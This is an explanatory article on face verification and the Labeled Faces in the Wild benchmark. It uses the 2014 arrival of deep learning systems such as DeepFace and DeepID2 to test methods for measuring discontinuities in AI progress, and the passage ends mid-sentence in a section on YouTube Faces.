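# Face verification and the arrival of deep learning: a test of methods for forecasting jumps in AI capability

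## Face verification, its tests and the arrival of deep learning

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It is a branch of face recognition, which companies have sold since the late 1990s. Around 2014, researchers replaced hand-designed features with deep learning, in which a large network of simple units learns features from labelled examples. Error rates then fell steeply. Public measurements cover years before and after the change, so face verification is a good case for asking whether an apparent jump in AI ability was real and whether anyone could have predicted it.

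### Verification and identification

A passport gate is an everyday example of face verification. A traveller puts a passport on a reader, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares that picture with the one stored in the passport's chip. Frontex (2016), the European Union's border agency, defines automated border control as a system that can do this without human intervention. The traveller claims an identity by presenting the passport, and the software checks that one claim. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, phrase the question as "is this person who he claims to be?"

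Face identification looks for a person's identity without starting from a claimed one. British police take a picture of a suspect from a security camera, a phone or social media and search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and investigators receive any that pass the check. If the suspect is not in the database, the correct result is no match.

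### Scores and thresholds

In both tasks the software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system accepts a pair as the same person when the score is above it. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

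Suppose a system scores ten pairs of each kind as follows.

- Same person: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.44
- Different people: 0.68, 0.55, 0.49, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.07

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% (0.68 and 0.55 get through) | 10% (0.44 fails) | 17 of 20 |
| 0.60 | 10% (0.68 gets through) | 20% (0.58 and 0.44 fail) | 17 of 20 |
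| 0.70 | 0% | 30% (0.66, 0.58 and 0.44 fail) | 17 of 20 |

The software and its 85% accuracy are the same in every row; only the mix of errors changes. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the two sets of scores overlap. A better system reduces that overlap.

Which row an operator should prefer depends on the job. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the case of a phone in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). A phone that rejects its owner causes a second attempt and some annoyance, while a higher false match rate makes the phone less secure. Borders put numbers on this. For the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers foreign visitors, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets a false match rate of 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000, and requires the face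 check to reject fewer than 1% of genuine travellers at that setting. (The system is not yet in full use everywhere: officials have informally let nine countries delay the full checks, as Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported.)

Identification is harder than verification because each search makes many comparisons, and any of them can produce a false match. A false match rate of 0.05% is strict at a gate that makes one comparison per traveller, but in a search through 16.5 million records it yields about 8,250 wrong candidates for a single photograph. Search systems therefore need either a far stricter threshold or a person to review a short ranked list.

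Police forces face the trade-off too. In December 2025 Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported, from documents it had seen with the Guardian, that British police chiefs had raised the threshold for database searches because the system misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often than white men. Forces complained about the lost leads and got the change reversed. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly, a news aggregator quoting the same investigation. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to misidentification as of March 2026.

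### A public benchmark and a government test

Most of the record before and after 2014 comes from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark that anyone can download. Earlier face databases varied lighting, pose or expression under controlled conditions, and by 2006 systems did very well on some of them but still did badly on ordinary pictures. In 2007 Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced LFW in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, with 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, none of them taken for face recognition. They called the task "pair matching" and reserved "face verification" for comparison against a fixed set of known people, but later writers on LFW call pair matching "verification". An automatic face detector selected the photographs, so they are less varied than the name suggests, with few faces seen from the side, above or below.

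The score is accuracy on 6,000 pairs of photos, half of them showing the same person. Developers split the pairs into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this with each part as the test and average the ten results. Nobody in the test part appears in the training parts. Guessing would give 50%, and each pair counts for one sixtieth of a percentage point.

The rules developers choose determine what else they may train on. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues list six sets of rules in a later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. The strictest allows only LFW's own images, and the loosest allows unlimited labelled photographs of other people. They kept the strict versions because when a team trains on a huge private collection, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from the data.

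The survey also gives the human scores that many papers treated as the target. People scored 99.2% on the full pictures, 97.53% on tight crops of the face, and 94.27% when they saw only hair, body and background. Many of the faces belong to celebrities whom the human judges already knew, so these figures overstate how well people match unfamiliar faces. The 94.27% score also means that an LFW pair can contain clues unrelated to the face.

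LFW's greater weakness is its small size. It has 3,000 different-person pairs, so the border rule of 5 false matches in 10,000 would be one or two pairs, too few to measure that rate. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, call LFW an easy task because it tests verification at very high false match rates.

Those three work at NIST, whose own tests are the other main source of evidence. Developers send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers cannot see, such as police mugshots. For verification, staff fix the false match rate and report the false non-match rate that results. In the small example above, that means finding the threshold at which one different-person pair in ten gets through, and then counting the same-person pairs that fail. The real settings are much tougher: Phillips and colleagues give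 results from the 2006 and 2010 tests at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The verification test is still running. In October 2026 it covered six kinds of comparison, with images ranging from visa photographs and mugshots to pictures from border crossings and kiosks, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a company's commentary on the results. (FRTE, for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, has been the name since 2023; older results appear under FRVT.)

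Hidden images make it much harder to tune a system to the test. But NIST treats each program as a black box, so its measurements alone are not enough to explain why errors fell. Most academic groups active in face recognition did not take part in the 2018 identification test, so LFW is the better record of what university researchers were trying.

### The pipeline before deep learning

Before 2014 a typical system worked in four stages. It found the face in each picture and aligned it, shifting and rotating it until the eyes and mouth sat in standard positions. It then computed features, numbers that describe the look of the face, and compared the two sets of features.

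People designed the features by hand. A common one, the local binary pattern, records for each pixel which of its neighbours are brighter and counts how often each pattern occurs in a patch of the face. One strong system from 2013, which Learned-Miller and colleagues describe, took such measurements around 27 facial landmarks at five scales and reduced the result to 400 numbers. A statistical model then compared how probable the descriptions of two images were if they came from one person with how probable they were if they came from two.

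Machine learning was already in use, but mostly in the final step, the comparison of faces. The 2013 system learned that comparison from 99,773 images of 2,995 people, while it computed its features by rules its designers had written. Researchers improved results largely by adding features, and the leading systems used tens of thousands.

A convolutional neural network learns its features from data, replacing the hand-written recipe. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image and gives a high output wherever the image resembles the pattern in the grid. The first layer of filters detects edges and texture, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones to detect larger structures. Training starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on labelled images and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. More labelled faces can therefore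 improve the features too, where previously they improved mainly the comparison.

A group used a convolutional network to compare faces in 2005, and researchers had tried several more networks on LFW by 2014. The 2014 systems applied the same idea on a larger scale.

### DeepFace

The best-known 2014 system was Facebook's *DeepFace*, by Taigman, Yang and colleagues, which kept the four stages but rebuilt the middle two.

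The software first aligns the face. It finds six points (on the eyes, nose tip and mouth) and scales, rotates and shifts the picture until they reach fixed positions. This cannot correct a head turned to one side, so the software next finds 67 points and matches them to the same points on a generic three-dimensional head, an average of many scans. It uses the match to estimate the camera angle, then divides the face into triangles and warps each one to where it would be in a frontal view. A small correction keeps some of each person's own geometry, since otherwise every face would take on the shape of the average head.

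The aligned face enters the network as a colour image of 152 by 152 pixels. The first layer applies 32 filters. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which makes the output less sensitive to slight misalignment, and another layer applies 16 filters. The next three layers differ from the usual design in that each location has its own filters, because on an aligned face the region around the eyes always falls in the same place and looks nothing like the region around the mouth. This multiplies the number of weights, and Taigman and colleagues could train so many only because they had so much data. Two fully connected layers finish the network, which has more than 120 million weights.

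They trained it to name people. The training set held 4.4 million labelled Facebook photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 pictures each. For every photograph the last layer produces one number *o* per person, and a formula turns these into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(o_k) / Σ_h exp(o_h)

Training minimises −log p(k), where p(k) is the probability the network assigns to the correct person k. This penalty is about 0.69 when p(k) is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%. Fifteen passes over the photographs took three days.

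None of the 4,030 people appear in LFW, so the names are useless there. Taigman and colleagues therefore discarded the last layer and used the output of the layer before it, 4,096 numbers, as the template. In the simplest version of the final comparison, they scaled each template to length one and multiplied the two together number by number. The sum of the products is the similarity score. A second version used a weighted distance,

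χ²(f, g) = Σ_i w_i (f_i − g_i)² / (f_i + g_i)

with the weights w learned from LFW's training pairs. The best result combined several networks.

| System | LFW accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system (2013) | 96.33% | 220 |
| DeepFace, one network, simple comparison | 95.92% | 245 |
| DeepFace, one network, weighted comparison | 97.00% | 180 |
| DeepFace, combined networks | 97.35% | 159 |
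| People, cropped faces | 97.53% | 148 |

The final system cut the remaining error by more than a quarter. That is good progress for one year, but the gain was only 61 pairs, and the earlier system's published standard error (1.08 points) is as large as the gap between the two systems. The simple comparison is in some ways more striking, because it came within half a point of the record without any training on LFW.

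Taigman and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or replaced. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the flat, two-dimensional alignment and 87.9% with no alignment. Their new alignment with older features in place of the network gave 91.4%. On a separate task, naming people in Facebook photographs held back from training, the error rose from 8.7% to 20.7% when they trained on a tenth of the images. Both the network and the data therefore mattered, and both had changed at once. Facebook's collection was about 44 times the size of the one used for the 2013 system.

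People close to the change described it differently. Taigman and colleagues wrote that accuracy on LFW "marches steadily" towards the human level, which sounds like a trend continuing, yet their system more than halved the best previous error on a benchmark of YouTube videos. Grother and colleagues, looking back in 2018 at NIST's identification tests, called the move to convolutional networks a revolution and the years from 2010 to 2013 evolution. Was the switch a discontinuity (a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate), a change of slope (a lasting shift in the rate), or neither? And who could have said so using only the evidence available beforehand?

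## How to assemble a record of the best results

The first step in judging whether the 2014 results broke with the earlier trend is to list every result that beat all previous ones, with its date and error rate. LFW is a good benchmark for this because its curators kept a public results page and a dated log of additions. It also presents most of the problems that come up in compiling such a list.

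The table below gives the frontier, meaning the best result reported up to each date, under the rules that let developers train on labelled faces from outside Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The dates are when each result appeared on the LFW results page, according to the website's change log. The scores and most of the training figures come from the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues.

| Listed | System | Accuracy (%) | Error (%) | Labelled outside images |
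|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Combined system | 76.18 ± 0.58 | 23.82 | none |
| Oct 2009 | Attribute and simile classifiers | 84.52 (first published as 85.29 ± 1.23) | 15.48 | up to 600 each of 60 people |
| Jun 2011 | Associate-predict | 90.57 ± 0.56 | 9.43 | – |
| Aug 2011 | Face.com (company) | 91.30 ± 0.30 | 8.70 | from a collection of 31 billion |
| Jul 2012 | Tom-vs-Pete | 93.30 ± 1.28 | 6.70 | – |
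| May 2013 | High-dimensional features | 95.17 ± 1.13 | 4.83 | 99,773 |
| Oct 2013 | Transfer learning | 96.33 ± 1.08 | 3.67 | 99,773 |
| Mar 2014 | Face++ (company) | 97.3 | 2.7 | – |
| May 2014 | DeepFace | 97.35 ± 0.25 | 2.65 | 4.4 million |
| May 2014 | DeepID | 97.45 ± 0.26 | 2.55 | 203,000 |
| Jun 2014 | GaussianFace | 98.52 ± 0.66 | 1.48 | 200,000 pairs |
| Jun 2014 | DeepID2 | 99.15 ± 0.13 | 0.85 | 203,000 |
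| Dec 2014 | DeepID2+ | 99.47 ± 0.12 | 0.53 | 290,000 |
| Jan 2015 | Face++ (company) | 99.50 ± 0.36 | 0.50 | 5 million |
| Apr 2015 | DeepID3 | 99.53 ± 0.10 | 0.47 | 290,000 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 99.63 ± 0.09 | 0.37 | 260 million |
| 2015 | Tencent (company) | 99.65 ± 0.25 | 0.35 | 1 million |

A dash means that the survey gives no figure. The log has no line for Google's FaceNet or for Tencent, so their dates show only the year. Sources disagree about the size of some training sets. For example, *WebFace260M* (Zhu, 2021) gives 200 million images for FaceNet.

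Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers to judge traits such as gender and hair colour, and others to judge how closely a nose or mouth resembled that of a reference person. Associate-predict found a similar reference face and used it to predict how a person would look from another angle. Tom-vs-Pete combined many small classifiers, each trained to tell one pair of people apart. GaussianFace appeared in the same months as the convolutional networks, but it was a statistical model of another kind.

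### Which rules to follow

The curators began with two sets of rules. By 2014, so many teams were training on outside pictures that results within the old groupings were no longer comparable, and in May Learned-Miller and colleagues replaced those groupings with six new ones.

The sets of rules differ partly in how a team may use the names attached to LFW's own training pictures. Suppose the training pairs include pictures A and B of George Bush and, separately, pictures C and D of him. The "unrestricted" rules let a team use his name to pair A with C, but the "image-restricted" rules do not. The rules also differ in whether they allow no outside data, outside pictures without identities, or outside pictures with identities. "Label-free" outside data must not reveal that two pictures show the same person, which excludes even an unlabelled video of one face, since any two frames make a same-person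 pair. One set of rules, for systems that learn from no identity labels, uses a measure other than accuracy, so its results cannot be part of the series.

The most permissive rules are the natural choice for judging what AI can do. A border agency does not care where a system's training pictures came from, and all the leading deep networks of 2014 and 2015 entered under those rules. The drawback is that a record may reflect more data, a better method or both. The choice of rules also changes the shape of the series, as the best scores at the end of each year show.

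| End of year | No outside data (%) | Labelled outside data (%) | Any rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 78.47 | 76.18 | 78.47 |
| 2009 | 79.35 | 84.52 | 89.50 |
| 2010 | 79.35 | 84.52 | 89.50 |
| 2011 | 79.35 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| 2012 | 79.35 | 93.30 | 93.30 |
| 2013 | 87.47 | 96.33 | 96.33 |
| 2014 | 95.89 | 99.47 | 99.47 |

The 76.18% figure is a stand-in, because the system that produced it averaged the scores of two older programs and used outside pictures but not the identities of the people in them. The first entry to use identities came in October 2009.

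A system that kept to tighter rules is still a valid entry in the "any rules" column, because the permissive rules allow everything that the tighter ones do. Two such systems were already on the page when the attribute and simile classifiers arrived, one from July 2009 with 87.50% accuracy and one from August with 89.50%. Counting only systems that used labelled outside data, the error fell from 15.48% at the end of 2009 to 3.67% at the end of 2013. Counting all systems, it fell from 10.50% to the same 3.67%. The second trend is flatter, which makes the later drop look steeper, so the later drop should be compared with both trends.

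The column without outside data also has a late jump. Its error fell from 11.03% to 4.11% between September and December 2014, with a system that combined three kinds of image descriptor and used no deep network.

### Dates and company entries

A result can have a preprint date, a listing date and a conference date, sometimes months apart. The main table uses the listing date because that is when anyone following the benchmark could have seen the score, and a backtest may use only information available by its cut-off date.

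Preprints often give earlier dates, but they are not available for every result. *DeepFace for Unconstrained Face Recognition*, a set of slides by Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), lists nearly all conference papers for 2008 to 2013, but its "recent work" from 2014 consists of technical reports already online. Dating every result by its first appearance would move the newer results earlier and leave the older ones in place, which would exaggerate how quickly errors fell. Listing dates can also be late. One system from a 2012 conference seems to have been added to the page only in May 2013, though it would not have been a record on either date.

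These choices determine which group gets credit for the gain in spring 2014. Face++, a company's research group, reported 97.3% in a preprint that March, and the curators listed a Face++ entry on 17 March and Facebook's DeepFace on 19 May. If company entries count, Face++ made nearly all of the 61-pair gain over the 2013 record, and Facebook added about three pairs. Otherwise, Facebook made the whole gain. Either way, the best result at the end of May was almost the same.

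A capability exists whether or not its owner explains it, which is a reason to include company entries, but outsiders cannot check that the training data excludes everyone in the LFW test, as it must. When the curators cannot tell which rules a system followed, they may file it under the most permissive set, so the series used here also includes entries with unclear methods. Firms also have an incentive to seek the top spot because it brings publicity. For example, Professional Security, a trade publication, carried the camera maker Dahua's announcement of a new LFW record ahead of Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent. The main table includes company entries and marks them. Removing them would keep the record at 90.57% from June 2011 to July 2012, but would change the final record by one pair in 6,000.

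### Corrected scores

The attribute and simile score shows why a compiler should look for corrections. Kumar and colleagues' face detector missed a face in 53 of the 6,000 pairs, and they assumed average performance on those pairs, in effect counting about 85% of them as correct. LFW's rules count an unanswered pair as wrong. Removing the credit for those roughly 45 pairs lowers the score by about three quarters of a point, from 85.29% to 84.52%.

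The DeepFace slides show how much such errors can distort a series. Their chart of yearly progress joins eight scores obtained under three kinds of rules. The first three systems used no outside data (60.02%, 73.93% and 78.47%), the fourth used labelled outside data (85.54%), the next two used label-free outside data (88.00% and 92.58%), and the last two used labelled outside data again (95.17% and 96.33%). The 85.54%, from a later version of the attribute and simile system, is again uncorrected and should be 84.78%. The 88.00% came from a run that misapplied the rules, and the curators put a correct run at about 85%. Even 88.00% would not have been a record, because the page had listed 89.50% for more than a year.

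Taigman and colleagues also computed how much of the remaining gap to the human score of 97.53% each step had closed. They got 21% for the step from 85.54% to 88.00% and 48% for the step from there to 92.58%. With the corrected scores, the figures are about 2% and 60%. The correction changes two years of fairly good progress into a year of almost none followed by a large jump, but neither the lack of progress nor the jump is much evidence about face verification itself.

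Copying errors are smaller but common. The survey gives FaceNet's accuracy as 99.60% in one place and 99.63% in another. It also reports 22 wrong pairs, which out of 6,000 is an error of 0.37%, so 99.63% is correct.

### Margins of error

The ± figures need checking as well. The curators ask for the standard error of the mean, which Learned-Miller and colleagues define as the standard deviation of the ten part-scores divided by √10. Four records between 2009 and 2013 have margins above one point. If those margins were standard errors, most improvements from one record to the next in those years would be indistinguishable from noise.

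Those margins look too large. If a system gets a share *p* of the pairs right, chance alone gives a standard error of roughly

√(p(1 − p) / 6000)

At 96.33% accuracy, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.24 points, but the figure published for the 2013 transfer-learning system is 1.08. A standard error of 1.08 would mean that the ten part-scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, a very wide scatter around an average of 96%. Several teams probably published the standard deviation instead, and Kumar and colleagues label their figure that way. The same check makes Tencent's 0.25 suspect, since chance alone gives 0.08, while DeepFace's 0.25 and FaceNet's 0.09 are about right.

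This matters for DeepFace's 1.02-point lead over the earlier system, which is slightly smaller than that system's margin of 1.08. If the 1.08 is a standard deviation, the standard error is about 0.34 and the uncertainty of the lead is about 0.42, so the lead is more than twice its uncertainty. That is still modest evidence for a single step. The fall in the error rate from 8.70% to 3.67% between 2011 and 2013 is far outside the noise whether or not the 1.08 is a standard deviation.

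### Wrong labels

Some LFW pairs are mislabelled. In a "same person" pair labelled Debra Messing, one picture shows someone else, and two more pairs mix up different men called Jim O'Brien. The survey counted five such pairs, so a system that judged every pair correctly would score about 99.9%. The curators reported one more in 2017 and another in 2018. Their website lists seven, although its summary still gives the total as six. They have not corrected the labels, so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

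A perfect system would therefore have seven pairs marked wrong, an error of 0.12%. That hardly matters for DeepFace, which had 159 wrong pairs, but seven pairs would be a third of Tencent's 21. The published error therefore understates how fast real mistakes were disappearing near the end of the series. A score above 99.88% would be a bad sign, because the system would have to agree with at least one false label.

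### Human scores as reference lines

Kumar and colleagues obtained the human scores by showing each pair of pictures to ten online workers, who rated how confident they were that both showed the same person. The scores are based on the average of the ten ratings, so a typical individual would probably do somewhat worse. For the tight crops, the researchers blacked out nearly everything but the face, and the workers' error tripled.

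Each of the three lines gives a different date for "human level":

| What people saw | Human score (%) | First listed system above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hair, body and background | 94.27 | High-dimensional features | May 2013 |
| Tight crop of the face | 97.53 | GaussianFace | June 2014 |
| Full picture | 99.20 | DeepID2+ | December 2014 |

The 94.27% score is not a benchmark for face verification, because the workers saw no faces. The fair comparison for a system is whichever of the other two human scores was measured on images like its input. DeepFace used a warped crop of the face, so 97.53% is the closer comparison, and DeepFace fell 11 pairs short of it. DeepID2 fell three pairs short of the human score on full pictures.

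A trend should use the error rate, with human scores drawn on the chart for reference. Measuring progress as the share of the gap to human accuracy that a result closes gives different answers depending on which human score is used. The step from 95.17% to 96.33% cut the error by 24%, but it closed 49% of the gap to 97.53% and only 29% of the gap to 99.20%. Once GaussianFace passed 97.53%, the gap to that score became negative and could no longer be used to measure progress.

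### Where LFW stops being informative

By 2015 the leading systems' scores differed by only a few pairs. Later scores are even closer together. On HyperAI's leaderboard *Face Recognition On Lfw*, the top entries range from about 99.80% to 99.87%, or from 12 wrong pairs to 8. Seven pairs in the test are mislabeled, one fewer than the best entry gets wrong.

LFW's pairs are also easy. Most of its different-person pairs show two people picked at random, who seldom look alike, so another group built a variant that uses 3,000 pairs of lookalikes instead. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that the Face++ group, after reaching 99.50%, found that its system did worse in a real security check.

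Systems that perform similarly on LFW can differ widely when the test allows fewer false alarms. *LFW Dataset*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, gives identification results on the same photographs. When false alarms are allowed in one in ten searches for people outside the database, a network called CasiaNET finds 96.8% of the people in the database, and a newer ResNet finds 98.3%. At one in a hundred, the figures are 52% and 93%, and at one in a thousand, they are 13% and 79%.

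## How to measure a jump against the earlier trend

Errors on LFW clearly fell faster after 2013. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures a jump by the number of years the old rate of progress would have taken to produce the new result. The group calculated this for 38 trends, from the size of warships to the strength of chess programs, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure.

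### The procedure

1. Choose a metric and collect the best known result at each date. A new result needs at least two earlier ones, because otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.
2. Decide the shape of the earlier trend. The researchers normally allow only a straight line or an exponential. They treat a curve that does not bend upwards as a line, and they lean towards the exponential in ambiguous cases.
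3. Calculate the earlier rate as the average change between the first and last points of the trend. They do not fit a line through all the points.
4. Divide the new gain by that rate to get years of progress, then subtract the years that have passed since the last point.
5. Compare the answer with two thresholds. Ten years makes a "substantial" discontinuity and a hundred years a "large" one.

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in one jump has no discontinuity.

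Researchers using this procedure have to judge whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. A surprising new point is weaker evidence of a jump if the earlier points were few or scattered. Researchers also have to judge when an old trend has ended. One fast result does not change their estimate of the normal rate, but they start a new trend at the third point of a fast run.

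Error rates usually suit an exponential trend, in which the error halves every *H* years. The conversion is then

years = H × log₂(old error / new error)

The logarithm is the number of times the error halves. Cutting an error from 8% to 2% is two halvings, so with a halving time of three years it equals six years of progress. The halving time, *H*, is the length of the earlier record in years divided by the number of halvings in it, counted the same way.

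### LFW in years

Under the rules that allow labelled outside data, the best error on LFW was 15.48% in October 2009 and 3.67% in October 2013. That is 2.08 halvings in four years, or one every 1.9 years. (Dating the 3.67% system by its conference, in December 2013, gives 2.0.)

DeepFace cut the error from 3.67% to 2.65%, which is 0.47 halvings, or about 0.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Seven months had passed since the last record, so DeepFace came about four months early. That lead depends on leaving out company entries. Measured from the Face++ score of March 2014, DeepFace adds less than three weeks of progress.

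The bigger gains came in June, when *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) reported 99.15% accuracy for DeepID2, an error of 0.85%. The error had halved 2.1 times since the October 2013 record, which is 4.1 years of progress at the earlier rate in eight months (six if the count starts at the December conference). Subtracting the elapsed time leaves the field about three and a half years ahead of its old trend.

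No single result produced that gain. The largest steps, to GaussianFace and then to DeepID2, each equaled about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate, and both appeared on the results page in the same month. If the GaussianFace and DeepID teams had published nothing before DeepID2, the same progress would look like one large step. The size of a single step depends partly on how often teams publish, so the total over a few months is a better measure.

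The choice of baseline also affects the answer, but not by much. The flatter trend, which counts every system the permissive rules would allow, has a halving time of 2.7 years. On that trend, DeepFace equals 1.3 years of progress and the whole run to DeepID2 equals 5.8 years. Progress had also been speeding up before deep learning took over. The error halved every 28 months from October 2009 to June 2011, and every 17 months from July 2012 to October 2013. At the later rate, the run to DeepID2 equals three years of progress.

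So no result on LFW comes near the ten-year threshold. That is weaker evidence against a jump than it seems, because LFW had little room for one. Some of its labels are wrong, so even a perfect system would have a measured error of 0.12%. Going from 3.67% to 0.12% takes five halvings, or 9.6 years on the main trend, so even a perfect system in 2014 would have fallen short of the threshold.

### The change of slope

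The faster pace after 2013 is the clearer break from the earlier trend. In June 2015, *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy* (Liu, Deng et al., 2015) reported 99.77% accuracy for a system from the Chinese company Baidu. The error rate had fallen from 3.67% to 0.23% in 20 months, which is four halvings, or one every five months, compared with one every two years before.

The error halved about every four months up to DeepID2 and about every six months in the following year. Part of the slowdown comes from the seven mislabelled pairs. Without them, the average halving time over the 20 months is about four months.

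Under AI Impacts' rule for starting a new trend, the old trend ended in June 2014, when GaussianFace and DeepID2 followed Face++. The rule greatly affects the measured size of later advances. DeepID2+, in December 2014, for example, represented 1.3 years of progress at the old rate but less than three months at the new one.

The slope of a trend can change without a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes a similar case in land speed records. No car was ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records, but the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle.

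LFW is little help in judging whether the faster pace lasted. In *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) examined the 30 pairs that their Face++ system got wrong and put the practical limit of the benchmark at about 99.7%. Baidu passed that figure five months later, but scores then levelled off. *CosFace*, a well-known system from 2018, scored 99.73%, about two pairs worse than Baidu. With so few errors left, flat scores can mean either that progress stopped or that the test could no longer measure it.

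### Why the scale reverses the reading

The same record looks different in percentage points of accuracy. From October 2009 to October 2013, accuracy rose from 84.52% to 96.33%, or 3.0 points a year. DeepFace added 1.02 points, about four months of progress at that rate, but it arrived seven months after the previous best result, so on this scale it was late. Between October 2013 and June 2015, accuracy rose only 2.1 points a year, so by this measure deep learning seems to have slowed progress.

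A third scale is the average number of pairs a system judges per mistake, which is one divided by the error rate. The best system of October 2009 made a mistake every 6.5 pairs, and the best of October 2013 made one every 27. DeepFace made one every 38 pairs and DeepID2 one every 118.

The table shows how many years it would have taken, at the 2009–2013 rate of progress, to get from the October 2013 record to each later result. The time that actually passed has not been subtracted.

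| Result | In accuracy points | In halvings of the error | In pairs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 0.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| DeepID2 | 1.0 years | 4.1 years | 17 years |
| Perfect system, with seven bad labels counted against it | 1.2 years | 9.6 years | 160 years |

The run to DeepID2 is an ordinary year on the accuracy scale and a substantial discontinuity on the scale of pairs per mistake. The systems are the same in both columns, but the scales weight improvements differently. Accuracy points give equal weight to a fall in error from 15% to 14% and a fall from 2% to 1%. The logarithm gives the second fall ten times the weight of the first, and pairs per mistake gives it even more.

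Other fields have this problem too. In AI Impacts' study of ship sizes, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which curves upwards more steeply. A closer parallel is in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AlexNet, a convolutional network, cut the error in the annual image-labelling competition ImageNet to 16.4% in 2012, when no earlier entry had got below 25%. That jump equalled three years of progress when measured in raw error, four in the logarithm of the error and six in its reciprocal. There too the earlier trend was only two years long.

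AI Impacts preferred to measure AlexNet's progress by the logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate, reasoning that cutting error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Taigman and colleagues made a similar point about the face benchmark LFW, writing that "any progress now requires a substantial effort". In *more on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) withdrew an earlier claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down, because the claim rested on accuracy percentages, which must flatten as they near 100% however fast the errors disappear. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error, progress on five of six benchmarks looked steady or at least upward. But most of those results came from deep learning systems, so they show little about the switch to deep learning.

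The earlier LFW record can rule out one of the three scales, pairs per mistake. The yearly gain on that scale roughly quadrupled between the early and late parts of the 2009–2013 period, so a straight line was already a poor description before DeepFace, and the 17 years in the table should carry little weight. The other two scales fit about equally well, though both trends bend slightly. The yearly gain in accuracy points fell by a third over the period, while the halving time shortened by nearly two fifths.

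AI Impacts' rules don't help much here. The accuracy series does not bend upwards, so someone following the rules mechanically would treat it as a straight line and conclude that 2014 was a normal year. The better reason to reject the accuracy line for forecasting is that it soon gives impossible values. Extended from October 2013 at 3.0 points a year, it reaches 100% in January 2015 and keeps rising. A trend of halving error rates never falls below zero, so it at least gives a possible forecast.

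Accuracy points are still the right scale for some questions, such as how much people gain from fewer mistakes when each mistake does the same harm. On pairs like those in LFW, progress from 2009 to 2013 removed 118 mistakes per 1,000 pairs, and progress from then to DeepID2 removed 28 more, so most of the gain came before deep learning. Pairs per mistake suits the question of how long a system can run before a person has to step in, and by that measure DeepID2 was more than four times as good as any system from 2013. The question here is whether researchers were moving faster than before, and the halving scale suits that question.

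### YouTube Faces

The same procedure gives a larger number on a related benchmark, YouTube Faces, which Wolf, Hassner and Maoz introduced in June 2011 in *Face Recognition in Unconstrained Videos with Matched Background Similarity*. They searched YouTube for the people in LFW, kept 3,425 clips of 1,595 of them, and drew 5,000 pairs of clips, which they split and scored as in LFW. The clips are harder than LFW's news photographs because many are amateur footage with poor light and motion blur.

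The results page of Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces* website lists the benchmark's scores up to DeepFace, and *CosFace* (2018) lists most of the later ones.

| Year | System | Accuracy (%) | Labelled outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Matched background similarity | 76.4 ± 1.8 | none |
| 2013 | Four systems | 78.9 to 79.7 (best ± 1.8) | none |
| 2014 | DeepFace | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 4.4 million |
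| 2014 | DeepID2+ | 93.2 | 300,000 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 200 million |
| 2015 | DeepFR | 97.3 | 2.6 million |
| 2018 | CosFace | 97.6 | 5 million |

The error fell from 23.6% in mid-2011 to 20.3% in mid-2013, which is only 0.22 halvings in two years. At that rate it would halve every 9.2 years. DeepFace brought it down to 8.6%, or 1.24 halvings, and

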